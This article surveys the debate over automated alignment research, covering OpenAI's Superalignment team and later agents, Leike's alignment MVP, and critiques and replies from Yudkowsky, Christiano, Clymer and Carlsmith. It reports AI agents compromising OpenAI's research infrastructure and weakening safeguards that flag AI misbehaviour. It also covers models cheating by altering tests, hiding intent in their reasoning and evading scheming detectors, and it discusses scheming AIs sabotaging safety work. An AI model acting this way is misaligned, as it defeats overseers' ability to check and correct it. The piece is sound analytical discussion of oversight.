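# Getting AI to do our alignment homework: the dispute over automated alignment research

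## OpenAI's plan to build an automated alignment researcher

Automated alignment research uses AI systems to find out how to make other, usually more capable, AI systems act as people intend. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, made it the strategy of a dedicated research team in 2023, and its competitor Anthropic ran experiments with it in 2026. Supporters hope to multiply the effort going into a problem few people work on. Critics, most prominently the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, hold that an AI system able to do the work would already have to be trustworthy.

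### Alignment and the limits of human feedback

Alignment means getting an AI system to act as its developers or users intend, including when they cannot check what it does. Developers train a language model by adjusting its internal numbers until its outputs score well, rather than by writing rules for its behaviour, so they have to infer from tests how it will behave in other situations. AI is "grown more than designed", as OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki wrote in *An Alien Mind* (2026).

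Reinforcement learning from human feedback is a standard technique for training models. People compare answers that a model has written and mark the better one. Developers train a second model to predict these choices, then adjust the first so that its answers get high predicted scores. If raters prefer a wrong answer because it reads well, training pushes the model towards answers that read well. A competent rater can often find the mistake in a short piece of code, which limits the damage. But Anthropic gives the example of models that write millions of lines of code too complicated for people to understand. It could then become very hard to tell whether the models were doing what people wanted.

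OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) applied the same reasoning to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than the best humans across most intellectual work. OpenAI thought superintelligence could arrive within the decade. The company wrote that humans would not be able to supervise such systems reliably, so existing alignment techniques would not scale to them.

One set of remedies, called scalable oversight, uses AI to help humans judge AI work that they find hard to evaluate. A person who cannot find the bug in a long program may still recognise it once a second model points to the line. In 2024, OpenAI researchers trained critic models that comment on code to help human reviewers catch more bugs. But the reviewer then depends on the critic, which doesn't help if it misses bugs or doesn't report the ones it finds.

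Deliberate silence of this kind would be a form of scheming, in which an AI hides its real aims so that it can pursue them later. A scheming model would behave well whenever it judged that it was being tested, because its developers would retrain it if it behaved badly. The developers could then learn little from good test results. In controlled tests in 2025, OpenAI and the evaluation organisation Apollo Research found behaviour consistent with scheming in several leading models. In a footnote to its 2023 announcement, OpenAI had already listed assumptions that might fail in future, including the assumption that models cannot detect and undermine supervision during training.

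### The alignment MVP

In 2022 Jan Leike, then on OpenAI's alignment team and later its head of alignment, proposed a way round the difficulty. He reasoned that humans can solve only a tiny part of all problems, and that a complete solution to alignment may lie outside that part. He therefore set a smaller goal, which he called a "minimal viable product" (MVP) for alignment, after the start-up term for the simplest version of a product that is already useful. An alignment MVP is an AI system aligned well enough to speed up the research that aligns stronger AI. People would have to align only the next model in the series rather than a superintelligence, which Leike called a substantially easier problem in a 2023 interview, and that model would help align its successor.

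His argument starts from the premise that alignment researchers had many more promising projects than people to pursue them. If AI systems could take over more and more of the work, an organisation could make progress on alignment by spending money on compute, the processing power used to train and run AI systems.

Leike judged the AI of 2022 nowhere near good enough for this work, but the system would not have to be smarter than the best human experts. Machines work faster than people and can try many things in parallel, so a laboratory could ask for a hundred alignment ideas, or a million, and keep the best one. This assumes people can judge an idea more easily than they can come up with it, which Yudkowsky disputes.

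Leike also thought that the MVP would not need to be fully aligned. A system that helps with alignment research does not need the open internet or any other contact with the outside world. It could even withhold some of what it knows, as long as it sometimes says something helpful. If people can recognise a good alignment proposal, perhaps with the help of AI they trust, human feedback and its extensions might be enough to train such a system. He suggested starting by automating coding, where progress was already fast, and by training language models on the alignment literature so that researchers could discuss ideas with them.

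One of the downsides Leike conceded has since become more important. Empirical alignment researchers spend most of their time on the same activities as other machine-learning researchers, so a system similar in design to an alignment MVP could speed up AI progress more than it speeds up alignment. By the time AI contributes significantly to alignment, the automation of AI research in general may already be under way. Leike replied that this would very likely happen anyway, as soon as models were capable enough, and that work on an MVP would then leave the overall pace unchanged. His reply answers the charge that alignment researchers would be hastening the danger, but it does not show that alignment would keep up. That would require the laboratories to put enough of the new labour into alignment, when they could equally well use it to build the next model.

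### The Superalignment team

OpenAI acted on the proposal on 5 July 2023 by announcing the Superalignment team, led by Leike and Ilya Sutskever, a cofounder and the company's chief scientist at the time. The team's goal was to solve the core technical problems of superintelligence alignment in four years. It would build "a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher", which OpenAI would then run on vast amounts of compute to align superintelligence iteratively. The AXRP podcast interview *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023) describes a plan to first build a human-level researcher that people can trust, then solve the rest of the problem with its help.

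The technical part of the announcement is therefore about how to align that first researcher, which OpenAI divided into three tasks. The first was to develop a training method that still gives a signal on work people find hard to grade. Scalable oversight was to supply part of that signal. OpenAI also wanted to understand and control generalisation, meaning how far good conduct on tasks people can supervise carries over to tasks they cannot.

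To validate the trained model, OpenAI planned to automate searches for problematic behaviour and problematic internals. Searching the internals matters because they might still reveal scheming in a model that behaves well only when observed. Finally, the team would stress test the whole procedure by deliberately training misaligned models and confirming that its techniques detected the worst kinds of misalignment. This test is useful because the right answer is known beforehand, but its value depends on how closely the planted faults resemble those that arise by accident.

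In a footnote, OpenAI also said it would count the problem as solved only once its evidence and arguments had convinced other researchers in machine learning and AI safety. If the team fell short of very high confidence, its findings should at least help OpenAI and others plan. So even if an automated researcher produced a correct solution, the task would remain unfinished until human experts, who disagree about much in this field, accepted the evidence for it.

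For resources, OpenAI promised 20% of the compute it had secured by July 2023, spread over the four years.

The team lasted ten months. Leike announced his resignation on 17 May 2024, a few days after Sutskever left. He had disagreed with the leadership over the company's core priorities, as Goldman and Kahn reported in *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety* (2024). OpenAI then told the roughly 25 remaining members that it was disbanding the team and reassigning them within the company. Leike joined Anthropic, where his team again worked on how to align an automated alignment researcher.

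Six people familiar with the Superalignment team's work, all speaking anonymously, told Kahn (2024, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*) that the team never received anything close to the promised 20%. OpenAI reassessed its compute budget every quarter, and researchers could ask for more chips between reviews, but the sources said that the leadership routinely turned down the team's requests. Most said the shortage was worst in the months after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, and lost his influence once Altman returned. One said the shortage had existed from the beginning. In December 2023 the team published experiments in which a weaker model supervised a stronger one, but one source said that the lack of compute held up its more ambitious ideas. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's request for comment.

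The pledge itself was part of the trouble. One source said nobody told the team how to calculate the 20%, which could have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or very little at first and most of it at the end. OpenAI's announcement also dedicated the compute to "solving the problem of superintelligence alignment" rather than to the team specifically. The new team was the company's main bet, but many others were to contribute.

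In a letter, senators asked OpenAI to state by 13 August whether it planned to honour the commitment (US Senate, 2024). On 1 August Altman posted that the company was committed to giving at least 20% of its computing resources to "safety efforts across the entire company" (reproduced in Engadget's *OpenAI vows to provide the US government early access*, 2024). He presented this as what OpenAI had said the previous July, but the category is broader, since it could include safety tests of current products that have nothing to do with superintelligence. In April 2026 Tech Brew reported *The New Yorker*'s finding that the team had received only about 1% to 2% of the company's compute, on its oldest hardware.

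The episode provides little evidence on whether AI can do alignment research, because OpenAI broke up the team long before its deadline. But Leike's argument also depends on companies choosing to use their compute for alignment, and according to the sources, OpenAI did not do so despite its public promise. After Leike left, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described an approach to safety that relied more on rigorous testing of the models under development than on theoretical work for much stronger ones.

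### An automated AI researcher by 2028

OpenAI has since returned to the idea with a wider target. According to eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* (2026), Altman set a goal in October 2025 of having an intern-level AI research assistant by September 2026 and a more capable automated AI researcher by March 2028. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 6 September, reports that the company has reached the first goal. It defines an intern as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

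OpenAI plans for its 2028 system to work on both deep learning and alignment under human supervision. "An automated AI researcher can also be an automated safety or alignment researcher," the company wrote. That is true, but Leike described this situation as a risk in 2022. The Superalignment team was meant to build an alignment researcher, while OpenAI is now building a general AI researcher that could be used for alignment, among other things.

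OpenAI can now turn compute into research labour, as Leike had hoped. In October 2026, OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks with software tools) ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). Running time is a poor measure of quality, so the second instalment of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), subtitled *The jagged frontier* and published on 18 November, also estimates how often the agents succeed without human help. The following figures come from EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026).

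| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
| Four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |

The rates roughly doubled or more in seven months. OpenAI cautioned that its researchers may have changed which tasks they hand over, so some of the rise could come from better delegation rather than better agents. Success also varied widely by type of work. Between August and mid-October, agents succeeded in 79% of cases when monitoring training runs for problems, but in only 25% when writing the code that runs finished models for users.

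The figures are indirect evidence about alignment research, because they cover OpenAI's research in general and apply to alignment only to the extent that it resembles the rest. At least the earlier September estimates also have a selection effect. An AI classifier judged whether agents had succeeded, and OpenAI excluded tasks whose outcome remained uncertain. Research with hard-to-judge results, which includes much alignment research, is therefore more likely to be left out.

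In interviews for the November report, OpenAI's own staff criticised the agents' judgement of what is worth researching and complained of "AI slop", The Rundown AI reported. They credited humans with the ideas they discussed from GPT-6 Astra, but said that OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, had helped produce key insights for that model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" of keeping an edge in ideas. High-level planning made up a minimal share of what agents wrote in the months to August. People still set the priorities and decided whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system.

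OpenAI estimates that staff work on safety and alignment rose by 77% between January and September 2026, the largest absolute increase of any research area it tracked. EconoTimes reported that the company attributed the increase to new hires, staff moving from other work and the aftermath of a July incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

Events that summer also made it harder to defend Leike's assumption that an alignment MVP would not need access to the internet or the outside world. The agents of 2026 write and run code inside OpenAI's own systems. In July OpenAI discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, and it temporarily shut down the service in which it trained them. After the Hugging Face incident, it paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In October it reported that two internal coding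 agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behaviour. An automated alignment researcher would work on such safeguards, so it would be hard to deny it access to them.

Pachocki wants AI's help with alignment but distrusts the pace at which that help is arriving. He sees the central problem as generalisation, meaning whether a model keeps to the values it learned in training when it faces unfamiliar situations. No satisfactory theory of this exists, and he thinks researchers are unlikely to develop one soon without more powerful AI. He also points out that past advances in alignment came out of general AI progress. Human feedback was key to the early AI assistants, and researchers could monitor a model's written reasoning only once companies had built models that reason in writing. He therefore wants to build an automated researcher, iterate with it on the alignment problem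 and construct the safety case for each stronger system step by step.

In the meantime researchers have to test what they cannot predict. OpenAI's main tool for this is monitoring its models' written reasoning, which it avoids training on so that a model has no direct incentive to hide a bad intention there. Pachocki says OpenAI can rely on this less and less. The reasoning increasingly blends with messages to people and other AIs, which the company does have to supervise. Models are getting better at manipulating their own reasoning, and they can do more without writing any of it down. Current training methods also improve easily measured abilities faster than those that are hard to quantify. If that holds for research, an automated researcher will become good at raising benchmark scores before it becomes good at judging whether a model is safe.

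Pachocki concludes that "no lab has solved alignment and monitoring to a sufficient degree" to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer. He wants to use automated research to strengthen alignment, keep people in the loop, and coordinate slowdowns wherever confidence in the safeguards falls behind. OpenAI has said it will slow or stop on its own if it finds the risk unacceptable. Pachocki doubts this is enough and calls for mandatory safety thresholds that outside auditors, governments or international bodies could enforce.

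## Yudkowsky's charge of circularity and the replies

On 29 March 2023 Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote in TIME that OpenAI openly intended to "make some future AI do our AI alignment homework". The Superalignment team did not exist yet, but Leike had published his proposal for an alignment MVP the year before. Yudkowsky objects that such plans are circular, because people would need an AI they can trust to find out how to build one.

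Yudkowsky explains the reasoning behind the remark in *AGI Ruin* (2022), a list of 43 numbered arguments that he wrote for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the nonprofit he cofounded. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Yudkowsky thinks aligning it is possible, and that people with a textbook from a hundred years in the future could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months. Without the textbook, he argues, they have to succeed on the first try with an AI capable of killing everyone, because if they failed, nobody would be left to learn from the mistake.

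### An AI too weak to be dangerous

Yudkowsky thinks a careful developer cannot just build a harmless AI and stop, because a less careful one will soon build a dangerous AI. The careful developer's AI would have to take some drastic action, which he calls a pivotal act, to prevent this. His example, which he says he doesn't advocate, is destroying all the world's GPUs, the chips that run AI. In item 7 he argues that there are no "pivotal weak acts", since an AI that is safe only because it is weak cannot stop every other developer, and if the task were easy enough for such an AI, people could already do it themselves.

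Yudkowsky argues that an AI weak enough to be safe regardless of its goals cannot solve the alignment problem, and that developers can safely use a stronger one only if they have already aligned it.

But item 7 is about acts that change the world, not research. A paper on alignment doesn't prevent anyone from building anything, and an AI can write one without being able to destroy every GPU on Earth. The dilemma applies to alignment research only if the decisive research requires about as much capability as the decisive act, and Yudkowsky doesn't argue for that in item 7.

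Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who invented reinforcement learning from human feedback, predicted instead in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022) that AI would become useful for alignment before it became catastrophically dangerous. It would generate ideas, find problems with them and propose changes, at first in a small way. By the time AI could double the pace of AI research, he thought, it could greatly speed up alignment research too. He also saw no need for a single pivotal act, because aligned AI systems could reduce the danger gradually by advancing alignment research, demonstrating the risk convincingly and using up resources that a misaligned AI could otherwise use to grow explosively.

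So far, events have favoured Christiano's view of the order in which things would happen. OpenAI's agents already do useful research without having caused a catastrophe, though the July security breach showed that they are not harmless. But saving researchers time is much less than solving alignment. Christiano conceded that faster research does not make the problem go away, since it is unclear why AIs would solve alignment if humans don't.

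### From safe training to dangerous use

In item 10, Yudkowsky argues that developers cannot train an AI by letting it do lethal things and penalizing it afterwards. They have to train it where mistakes are harmless and rely on its good conduct carrying over to situations where mistakes could be lethal. In item 31, he adds that developers cannot confirm that it has carried over by watching the AI, since a scheming AI can mislead them even about how much it understands.

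In research, conditions are safe while people can check the AI's answers and become dangerous when they rely on it for answers they can't check. A scheming model could report its results honestly whenever researchers might catch it lying, then recommend an unsafe training method for its successor when they couldn't. Keeping the model off the internet, as Leike proposed in 2022, would not prevent this. Yudkowsky also thinks an AI much smarter than people could probably escape just through the outputs people read, although Leike had a much weaker system in mind.

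Christiano replies that developers never have to make one big leap from low to high intelligence. They can keep training as capability rises, so that each system differs only a little from the previous one. He also expects early powerful systems to learn small tasks with quick feedback, then combine these skills in large projects that would involve many people at first and fewer over time. He agrees with Yudkowsky that developers must get alignment right on the first critical try, but he thinks Yudkowsky often confuses this with the claim that they can learn nothing from experiments before it. For example, researchers can study deception in models too weak to do much harm with it.

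Small steps only help if the tests at each step would show that something has gone wrong. In item 14, Yudkowsky predicts that some failures will first appear in an AI that already expects to win against its makers. That AI may be only slightly more capable than the one before it, but it has an option no earlier AI had, and researchers can only imitate that situation in advance.

### Recognising good alignment research

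In items 28 to 30, Yudkowsky argues that people could not check the output that matters most, because a powerful AI considers options that people overlook and its outputs take effect in a world that people only partly understand. He thinks that if people could foresee every consequence of an AI's plan, the AI would be too weak to produce a plan that could save the world.

These items are also about action. A plan to destroy the world's GPUs has to work the first time, whereas researchers can read a proposal for training an AI, argue about it and test it on small models. To extend the argument to research, Yudkowsky has to show that researchers would still fail to tell good proposals from bad ones. He asserts this in items 38 and 40, writing that the field of AI safety cannot recognise real progress, so a billion dollars would buy mostly noise. He adds that hiring geniuses from fields with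 quick, clear feedback would not help much, because neither they nor their funders could tell good alignment work from bad.

In 2025 he turned this into a thought experiment, in a comment on an essay by the AI safety researcher Josh Clymer about handing safety work over to AI. Suppose that in 2020 Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work, wants an AI that would honestly tell it if its forecast of AGI in 2050 rested on groundless thinking and social conformity. It is allowed to train the AI only on its own material, not on MIRI's. Whenever it holds an essay contest about its own mistakes, the judges give the prize to someone who reassures them that the risk is even smaller than they think. Yudkowsky asked how Open Philanthropy could use these judges' approval to train an AI with better views than the organisation's own. He added that MIRI would face the same difficulty, because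 training pushes an AI to exploit the flaws in whatever check its trainers use.

Leike's 2022 proposal rests on the opposite premise, that judging an alignment idea is easier than coming up with one. He also argued that if people cannot recognise a good proposal even with AI assistance, proposals by humans would not help either, since nobody would know which to adopt. Christiano went further and wrote that verification is "much, much easier than generation in virtually every domain".

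The point about human proposals is incomplete because human and AI mistakes arise differently. Human researchers mostly try to be right, so their mistakes are mostly honest. Training an AI on reviewers' approval favours whatever looks right to them, including proposals with flaws they tend not to notice. Reviewers who are good at catching honest mistakes may still miss these flaws.

Cryptography, which came up in the 2022 discussion of Leike's proposal, partly supports both sides. Experts can recognise a good cipher more easily than they can design one. But they have put much of their effort into learning which attacks to look for, and they still have no proof that AES, a widely used cipher, is secure. In the discussion of *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), the alignment researcher John Wentworth adds that outsourcing an AI system's alignment could be unsafe even if most of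 the system's properties were easy to verify, because people's survival could depend on a single property that is hard to check.

Evaluation can also be easier than generation and still not be accurate enough. In an example with invented numbers, an AI writes 1,000,000 alignment proposals, of which 1 in 1,000 is sound, and reviewers accept 90% of the sound ones. If they also accept 1% of the unsound ones, only about 8% of the accepted proposals are sound. If they accept 0.01% of the unsound ones, the share rises to about 90%. The last row of the table combines the weaker reviewers with a better author, whose proposals are sound 1 time in 10.

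| Sound proposals in the million | Unsound proposals that pass | Sound ones accepted | Unsound ones accepted | Sound share of all accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 900 | 9,990 | 8% |
| 1,000 | 0.01% | 900 | 100 | 90% |
| 100,000 | 1% | 90,000 | 9,000 | 91% |

If 1 proposal in 1,000 is sound, reviewers have to be about 1,000 times as likely to accept a sound proposal as an unsound one before an accepted proposal is more likely sound than not. Writing more proposals doesn't help, because the number of unsound proposals accepted grows in proportion to the number of sound ones. Leike acknowledged this problem in the discussion of his 2022 proposal, noting that reviewers can reject many good ideas, since more compute will produce others, but must not accept bad ones. He thought people were unlikely to meet this standard alone, except perhaps for the first useful systems, but he was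 more optimistic about people working with AI assistants.

If a second review had the same error rates as the first and made its mistakes independently, it would cut the share of unsound proposals that pass from 1% to 0.01%. About 89% of the accepted proposals would then be sound. But if both reviewers are copies of one model, they will probably miss the same flaws. A reader commenting on Leike's *Alignment is not solved* (2026) argued that human science corrects itself partly because different groups make different mistakes, and that a field staffed by one model or a few closely related ones would lose that protection. In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky suggests a worse possibility, that sufficiently intelligent AIs would cooperate to let each other's work through.

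Clymer wants to improve the AI that writes the proposals. He calls Yudkowsky's and Wentworth's worry "garbage in, garbage out", and in *Training AI to do alignment research we don’t already know how to do* (2025) he proposes training for truth-seeking as an answer. Graders would score how an AI reasons, for example whether it updates on evidence and identifies the important uncertainties, rather than whether they like its conclusion. They would use questions on which they have no strong opinion, such as how student loan policies will affect university enrolment. Developers could also train several agents under slightly different conditions and have them debate. To test the result, they could withhold everything written after 2020 and see whether the agents make superhuman forecasts and rediscover major research findings.

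This would help the imagined Open Philanthropy, whose judges are prejudiced about one question. They could train the AI on other questions and compare its forecasts with what happened. It would help less if people cannot recognise good reasoning about alignment at all. A test on withheld research can only cover results that people have already found and accepted. One commenter objected that an AI might notice when it has moved to original work that nobody can grade. Clymer concedes that the method fails if the AI is already scheming or mainly wants human approval, so developers would first have to rule that out by other means.

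### Whether a human-level researcher is enough

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, return to the plan in chapter 11 of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). In a passage that Clymer quotes, they write that a human-level AI could not solve the alignment problem, and that an honest one would admit it. They argue that only an AI smarter than humanity's geniuses could solve the problem, and that people should neither build nor trust such an AI before they have solved alignment.

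The book supplies the premise that item 7 lacked, which Leike rejects in *Alignment is not solved*. He still wants developers to align only a human-level automated researcher, not superintelligence, but adds that they should be able to trust it with alignment research more than they trust themselves. He argues that if humans can work out how to align superintelligence, a human-level automated researcher can too.

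The "if" matters because Yudkowsky does not think humans can do it in time, though in 2022 he granted that ordinary human science could solve the problem with a hundred years and unlimited retries. The question is how much of the missing time many fast human-level researchers could make up. In *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* (2025), Clymer imagines running 10,000 emulations of the best and most trustworthy researchers at ten times human speed, which would produce 100,000 researcher-years of work per year. Each emulation would get only ten years per calendar year to build one idea on another, and Clymer admits that this could matter a great deal. He suggests that the AIs might help arrange a short pause if they needed longer. They could run many more experiments on weak systems than people can, but they would get no extra tries at the first system able to kill everyone.

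Leike thinks such a researcher is close. He reports that the AI model Claude now writes almost all of the research code at Anthropic, and that versions since Claude 3.7 Sonnet have passed the alignment team's interview on brainstorming research ideas. Simple changes to training made the models behave much better over 2025, as measured by AI agents that try to provoke misconduct. But he calls this alignment "on easy mode", because people can still read and understand what the models produce. He also admits that his team made little progress that year on hard fuzzy tasks. These are tasks whose results take judgement to assess, and he counts alignment research among them.

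He expects that people can follow a human-level researcher's work because it is in their own field. That is plausible for one researcher but not for 10,000. Clymer gives the example of AI agents that finish 10,000 four-hour research tasks a day. Whoever approves their work would be a rubber stamp and would not notice if they were faking safety results. Scale is supposed to make up for the missing genius, but it also makes the work harder to check, so people would have to trust the researchers for reasons other than having read their work.

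### A chain and its first link

Clymer proposes that each AI align only a slightly more capable successor. In his example, people first train agents that reliably follow instructions on research projects that would take a human expert 12 months. They then ask these agents to build a system that is just as reliable on 24-month projects. For this to work, building such a system must itself be a 12-month project. More AI labour is available to check the work as it becomes harder to check. Several 12-month agents could together grade one 24-month agent. They could also supervise an agent more intelligent than they are by setting it hard forecasting problems from historical data and withholding the answers.

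Commenters on the essay replied that this assumes the conclusion, because the first agents would already have to be aligned. One pointed out that Claude still cheated on one-hour programming tasks. Such cheating is often easy to catch automatically, for instance when a model alters the tests its code has to pass. The commenter saw no comparable check for whether a change to an AI makes it more likely to follow complicated instructions.

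Yudkowsky is right that people must align the first AI researchers themselves. The alignment of every later system depends on this step, but that does not make the plan circular. It would be circular if people had to solve alignment for superintelligence before they could align a human-level AI researcher. They may not have to, since they can test a human-level system, compare its work with their own and restrict its access. Yudkowsky has not shown that the two problems are equally hard.

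The first automated researcher has to meet a higher standard than "human-level" suggests. It has to be capable enough to make progress where people have stalled, and honest even when nobody can check its work. If it is scheming, it can pass its aims on to its successor and report that all is well. Clymer considers detecting and preventing this the main problem left for humans, and he does not claim that anyone has solved it. He accepts that AI agents may already be misaligned by the time they can do hard research.

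Detecting scheming would not be enough on its own. In the discussion of Clymer's earlier essay, one critic argued that training a model against signs of scheming would probably teach it to scheme less visibly. Others suggested keeping the detector out of training and using it only to decide whether to discard a model and try a different training method. This puts much less pressure on models to evade the detector, but some pressure remains if developers keep trying until a model passes. Developers would also have to be willing to discard a capable model, possibly several times, while their competitors carried on.

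They would also need time to use the researcher before something much stronger replaced it. A commenter on *Critical review of Christiano's disagreements with Yudkowsky* noted that such plans depend on being able to stop at an AI that can do research on its own but is not yet far more competent than people. Christiano doesn't expect progress to pause there by itself. In 2022 he saw no strong technological hurdle near human level and thought AI could go from doing a tiny share of intellectual work to doing most of it within a few years.

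## Carlsmith's case for putting AI to work on safety

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith shares the worry about time and sees it as a reason to use AI for safety research. His essay *AI for AI safety* (March 2025) describes a feedback loop in which AI systems do more and more of the research that makes AI more capable, which speeds up progress. Safety research would probably fall behind if people still had to do all of it themselves. In a talk at Anthropic the next month, published as *Video and transcript of talk on automating alignment*, he said the problem might need only a little human labour, but he did not want to count on that.

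He therefore wants a second loop. People would take AI systems they can already use safely, have them help make stronger systems safe, and then put those stronger systems to the same work. This safety loop would have to outpace the capabilities loop or restrain it.

### The two loops and the sweet spot

Carlsmith compares the capability of a developer's most advanced AI with the highest level of capability the developer could handle safely. People lose control when the AI passes that safe level. He names three "security factors" that could prevent this: safety progress, which raises the safe level; capability restraint, which keeps AI development below it; and risk evaluation, which people use to find out how close the AI is to that level.

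AI could help with all three. Besides doing alignment research, it could find and fix the software flaws that a rogue AI would use to copy itself onto other computers. It could forecast the effects of a new system, and people could score its forecasts against what happened. It could also design ways for rival developers to check that the others are keeping to an agreed slowdown. Some of this would be useful even if nobody managed to automate alignment research.

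Carlsmith hopes for a "sweet spot" in which AI is capable enough to improve the security factors radically but cannot disempower humanity, given the precautions people have taken. Better precautions widen the sweet spot, and AI can help develop them. If people can slow AI development only for a limited time, he thinks the sweet spot may be the best time to do it, because earlier systems would be less useful and later ones could take over. But he doesn't consider the argument decisive. An early slowdown could make later ones easier by giving governments and companies practice, and he finds it reasonable to distrust anyone who promises to race ahead and slow down only when AI is close to being too dangerous.

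Carlsmith calls the zone beyond the sweet spot the "spicy zone", where AI could disempower humanity and people rely on it not wanting to. He expects that precautions alone will not contain a superintelligence, so anyone who builds one would first have to use the sweet spot to learn how to give AI trustworthy motives.

In these terms, Yudkowsky's dilemma about weak and strong AI amounts to the claim that there is no sweet spot. Carlsmith takes this possibility seriously. He also worries that AI development could pass through the sweet spot too fast for it to matter, or that people could fail to get useful safety work out of the AI during that period.

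### His objections to his own proposal

Carlsmith lists three core objections. People may fail to get good safety work from an AI because they can't tell whether it is doing the work well. An AI that wants power may sabotage safety work while working honestly on making AI more capable. And an AI with enough ability and access to help may also have enough to take over, so people would have to align it before using it. Leahy and colleagues, whom he quotes, call this an "ordering error" in such plans. His answer to them is the sweet spot, because people don't need to trust an AI's motives completely while it can't disempower them.

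Carlsmith's practical worries are that AI will learn to do capabilities research long before it can do safety research, that too little time will remain, and that companies will not invest enough. OpenAI's treatment of the Superalignment team is an example of this underinvestment.

One reader complained that Carlsmith had classified the objections people make rather than the ways future AI might fail. Carlsmith agreed that he risked staying too close to the existing debate, but asked which considerations he had missed.

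Another critic denied that there is a safety loop comparable to the capabilities loop, and argued that safety research is at a permanent disadvantage, that advances in AI will probably widen the gap, and that a pause is by far the most plausible way to close it. Someone else replied with a rough estimate that if a company had well-aligned AI systems that outdo top human experts, and devoted only 20% of its resources to alignment, it would get about as much alignment work in two months as 10,000 top experts do in eight years. The critic answered that this begs the question by assuming aligned AI. If the estimate is roughly right, though, a company could do a great deal of alignment research with a small share of its AI labour, provided that it could already trust the AI.

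### Automating experiments first

Carlsmith takes up that problem in the next essay of the series, *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (April 2025). He borrows Leike's term "alignment MVP" but sets a stricter standard. Leike's MVP only had to speed up alignment research, whereas Carlsmith's has to perform every intellectual task involved safely and at least as well as top human experts. People could still supervise it, for example by reading its work as it appears and stepping in when they see a problem.

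Carlsmith argues that building an MVP is no harder than building an aligned superintelligence. If people could build an aligned superintelligence unaided, they could also build an MVP and let it help. They might also succeed with an MVP where they would have failed without one. This is a good reason to prefer the MVP route to human research alone, but it doesn't show that either would work, and Carlsmith accepts that both might fail. People would then have to refrain from building superintelligence, or first enhance human researchers, for instance by running detailed simulations of human brains on computers.

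An AI capable of excellent alignment research might still fail to do it, even if it isn't scheming. It might tell its reviewers what they like to hear, produce work that nobody knows how to judge, or reward hack, which means raising the measured score without doing what the score was meant to measure. Alignment is also a young field with few experts and few examples of good work to train on, and developers may not bother with the tedious engineering that automating any job requires.

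Scheming makes all this harder because the AI can withhold good ideas, try to escape, or plan sabotage that stays hidden long after the review. Carlsmith compares it to an employee who hides bugs in a program. A code review that catches honest mistakes may miss these bugs, but it is good enough if the manager has other reasons to trust the employee. Similarly, people can judge AI research partly by studying the AI that wrote it, including how it behaves in many situations and what goes on inside it. For example, they could train it on easy physics problems, see whether it also does well on harder ones they can still check, and use the result to estimate how it will do on problems they can't check.

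In April 2025, Carlsmith thought it quite unlikely that existing models were scheming. He found it plausible that the first AI able to do top-level alignment research would not scheme either, if developers built it soon and with similar methods. Tests by OpenAI and Apollo Research that year make this less safe to assume. If such an AI did scheme by default, he would want developers to detect the scheming and prevent it. Only as a last resort would he use an AI that is still scheming for alignment research. He would limit it to work that people can check very thoroughly, and aim to learn enough from that work to rule out scheming in later systems.

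Some kinds of research are harder to check than others. Sometimes researchers only have to see whether a number has improved, such as a model's error in predicting text. In what Carlsmith calls normal science, they also have to interpret experiments, but new experiments can prove an interpretation wrong. He counts mathematics as normal science because people are good at checking proofs. In conceptual research, such as philosophy or predictions about the distant future, neither experiments nor proofs settle a question in time, so people can only think and argue about it. Carlsmith thinks people have a much worse record of reaching agreement on these questions.

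Much alignment research is normal science by this standard. One of Carlsmith's examples is an experiment by Baker and colleagues (2025) on models that cheat and reveal their intention in their written reasoning. The researchers trained against the revealing passages, and the models learned to hide the intention but still cheated. Another team can repeat the training, count how often the model mentions cheating and how often it cheats, and then test a different model. Such experiments run on computers, so alignment researchers can test ideas faster than biologists can.

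His examples of conceptual research include a 2018 proposal by Geoffrey Irving and colleagues to have two AI systems debate a question in front of a human judge, in the hope that an honest debater could expose a dishonest one. At the time, AI could not argue well enough for a realistic test, so readers had to judge the idea mostly by reasoning about it. Researchers can now test debate with real models, and Carlsmith notes that conceptual work often becomes testable like this. But whether debate would still work with AI far more intelligent than the judge remains a conceptual question for anyone deciding whether to build that AI.

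Carlsmith proposes to automate experimental research first, because people can check it, and then use large amounts of it to learn how to check conceptual research. For example, developers could keep recent results in string theory out of an AI's training data. Physicists from other fields, who can't judge string theory themselves, could then try to reach the same results with the AI's help. If a method of supervision works in this test, it may also work where nobody knows the answer. Researchers could also plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments and see whether AI assistance helps people find them.

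Carlsmith argues that this order isn't circular, since people wouldn't necessarily need to do much physics to build an AI that does physics. He is cautiously optimistic that an MVP can be built without major conceptual advances that can't be checked. The comparison with physics is more convincing for making the AI capable than for knowing when to trust it. Physicists can test an AI's theory against nature, but developers would have to extend their trust in the AI from string theory or philosophy to alignment.

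A commenter on the essay objected that experimental science also depends on conceptual work, because someone has to notice when an experiment doesn't measure what its authors think it measures. Carlsmith replied that he classifies research by how people can check it, not by the kind of thinking it takes. If an AI points out such a mistake, people can often test whether it is right. The commenter answered that people have no similar way to check an AI's assurance that a paper has no such mistakes.

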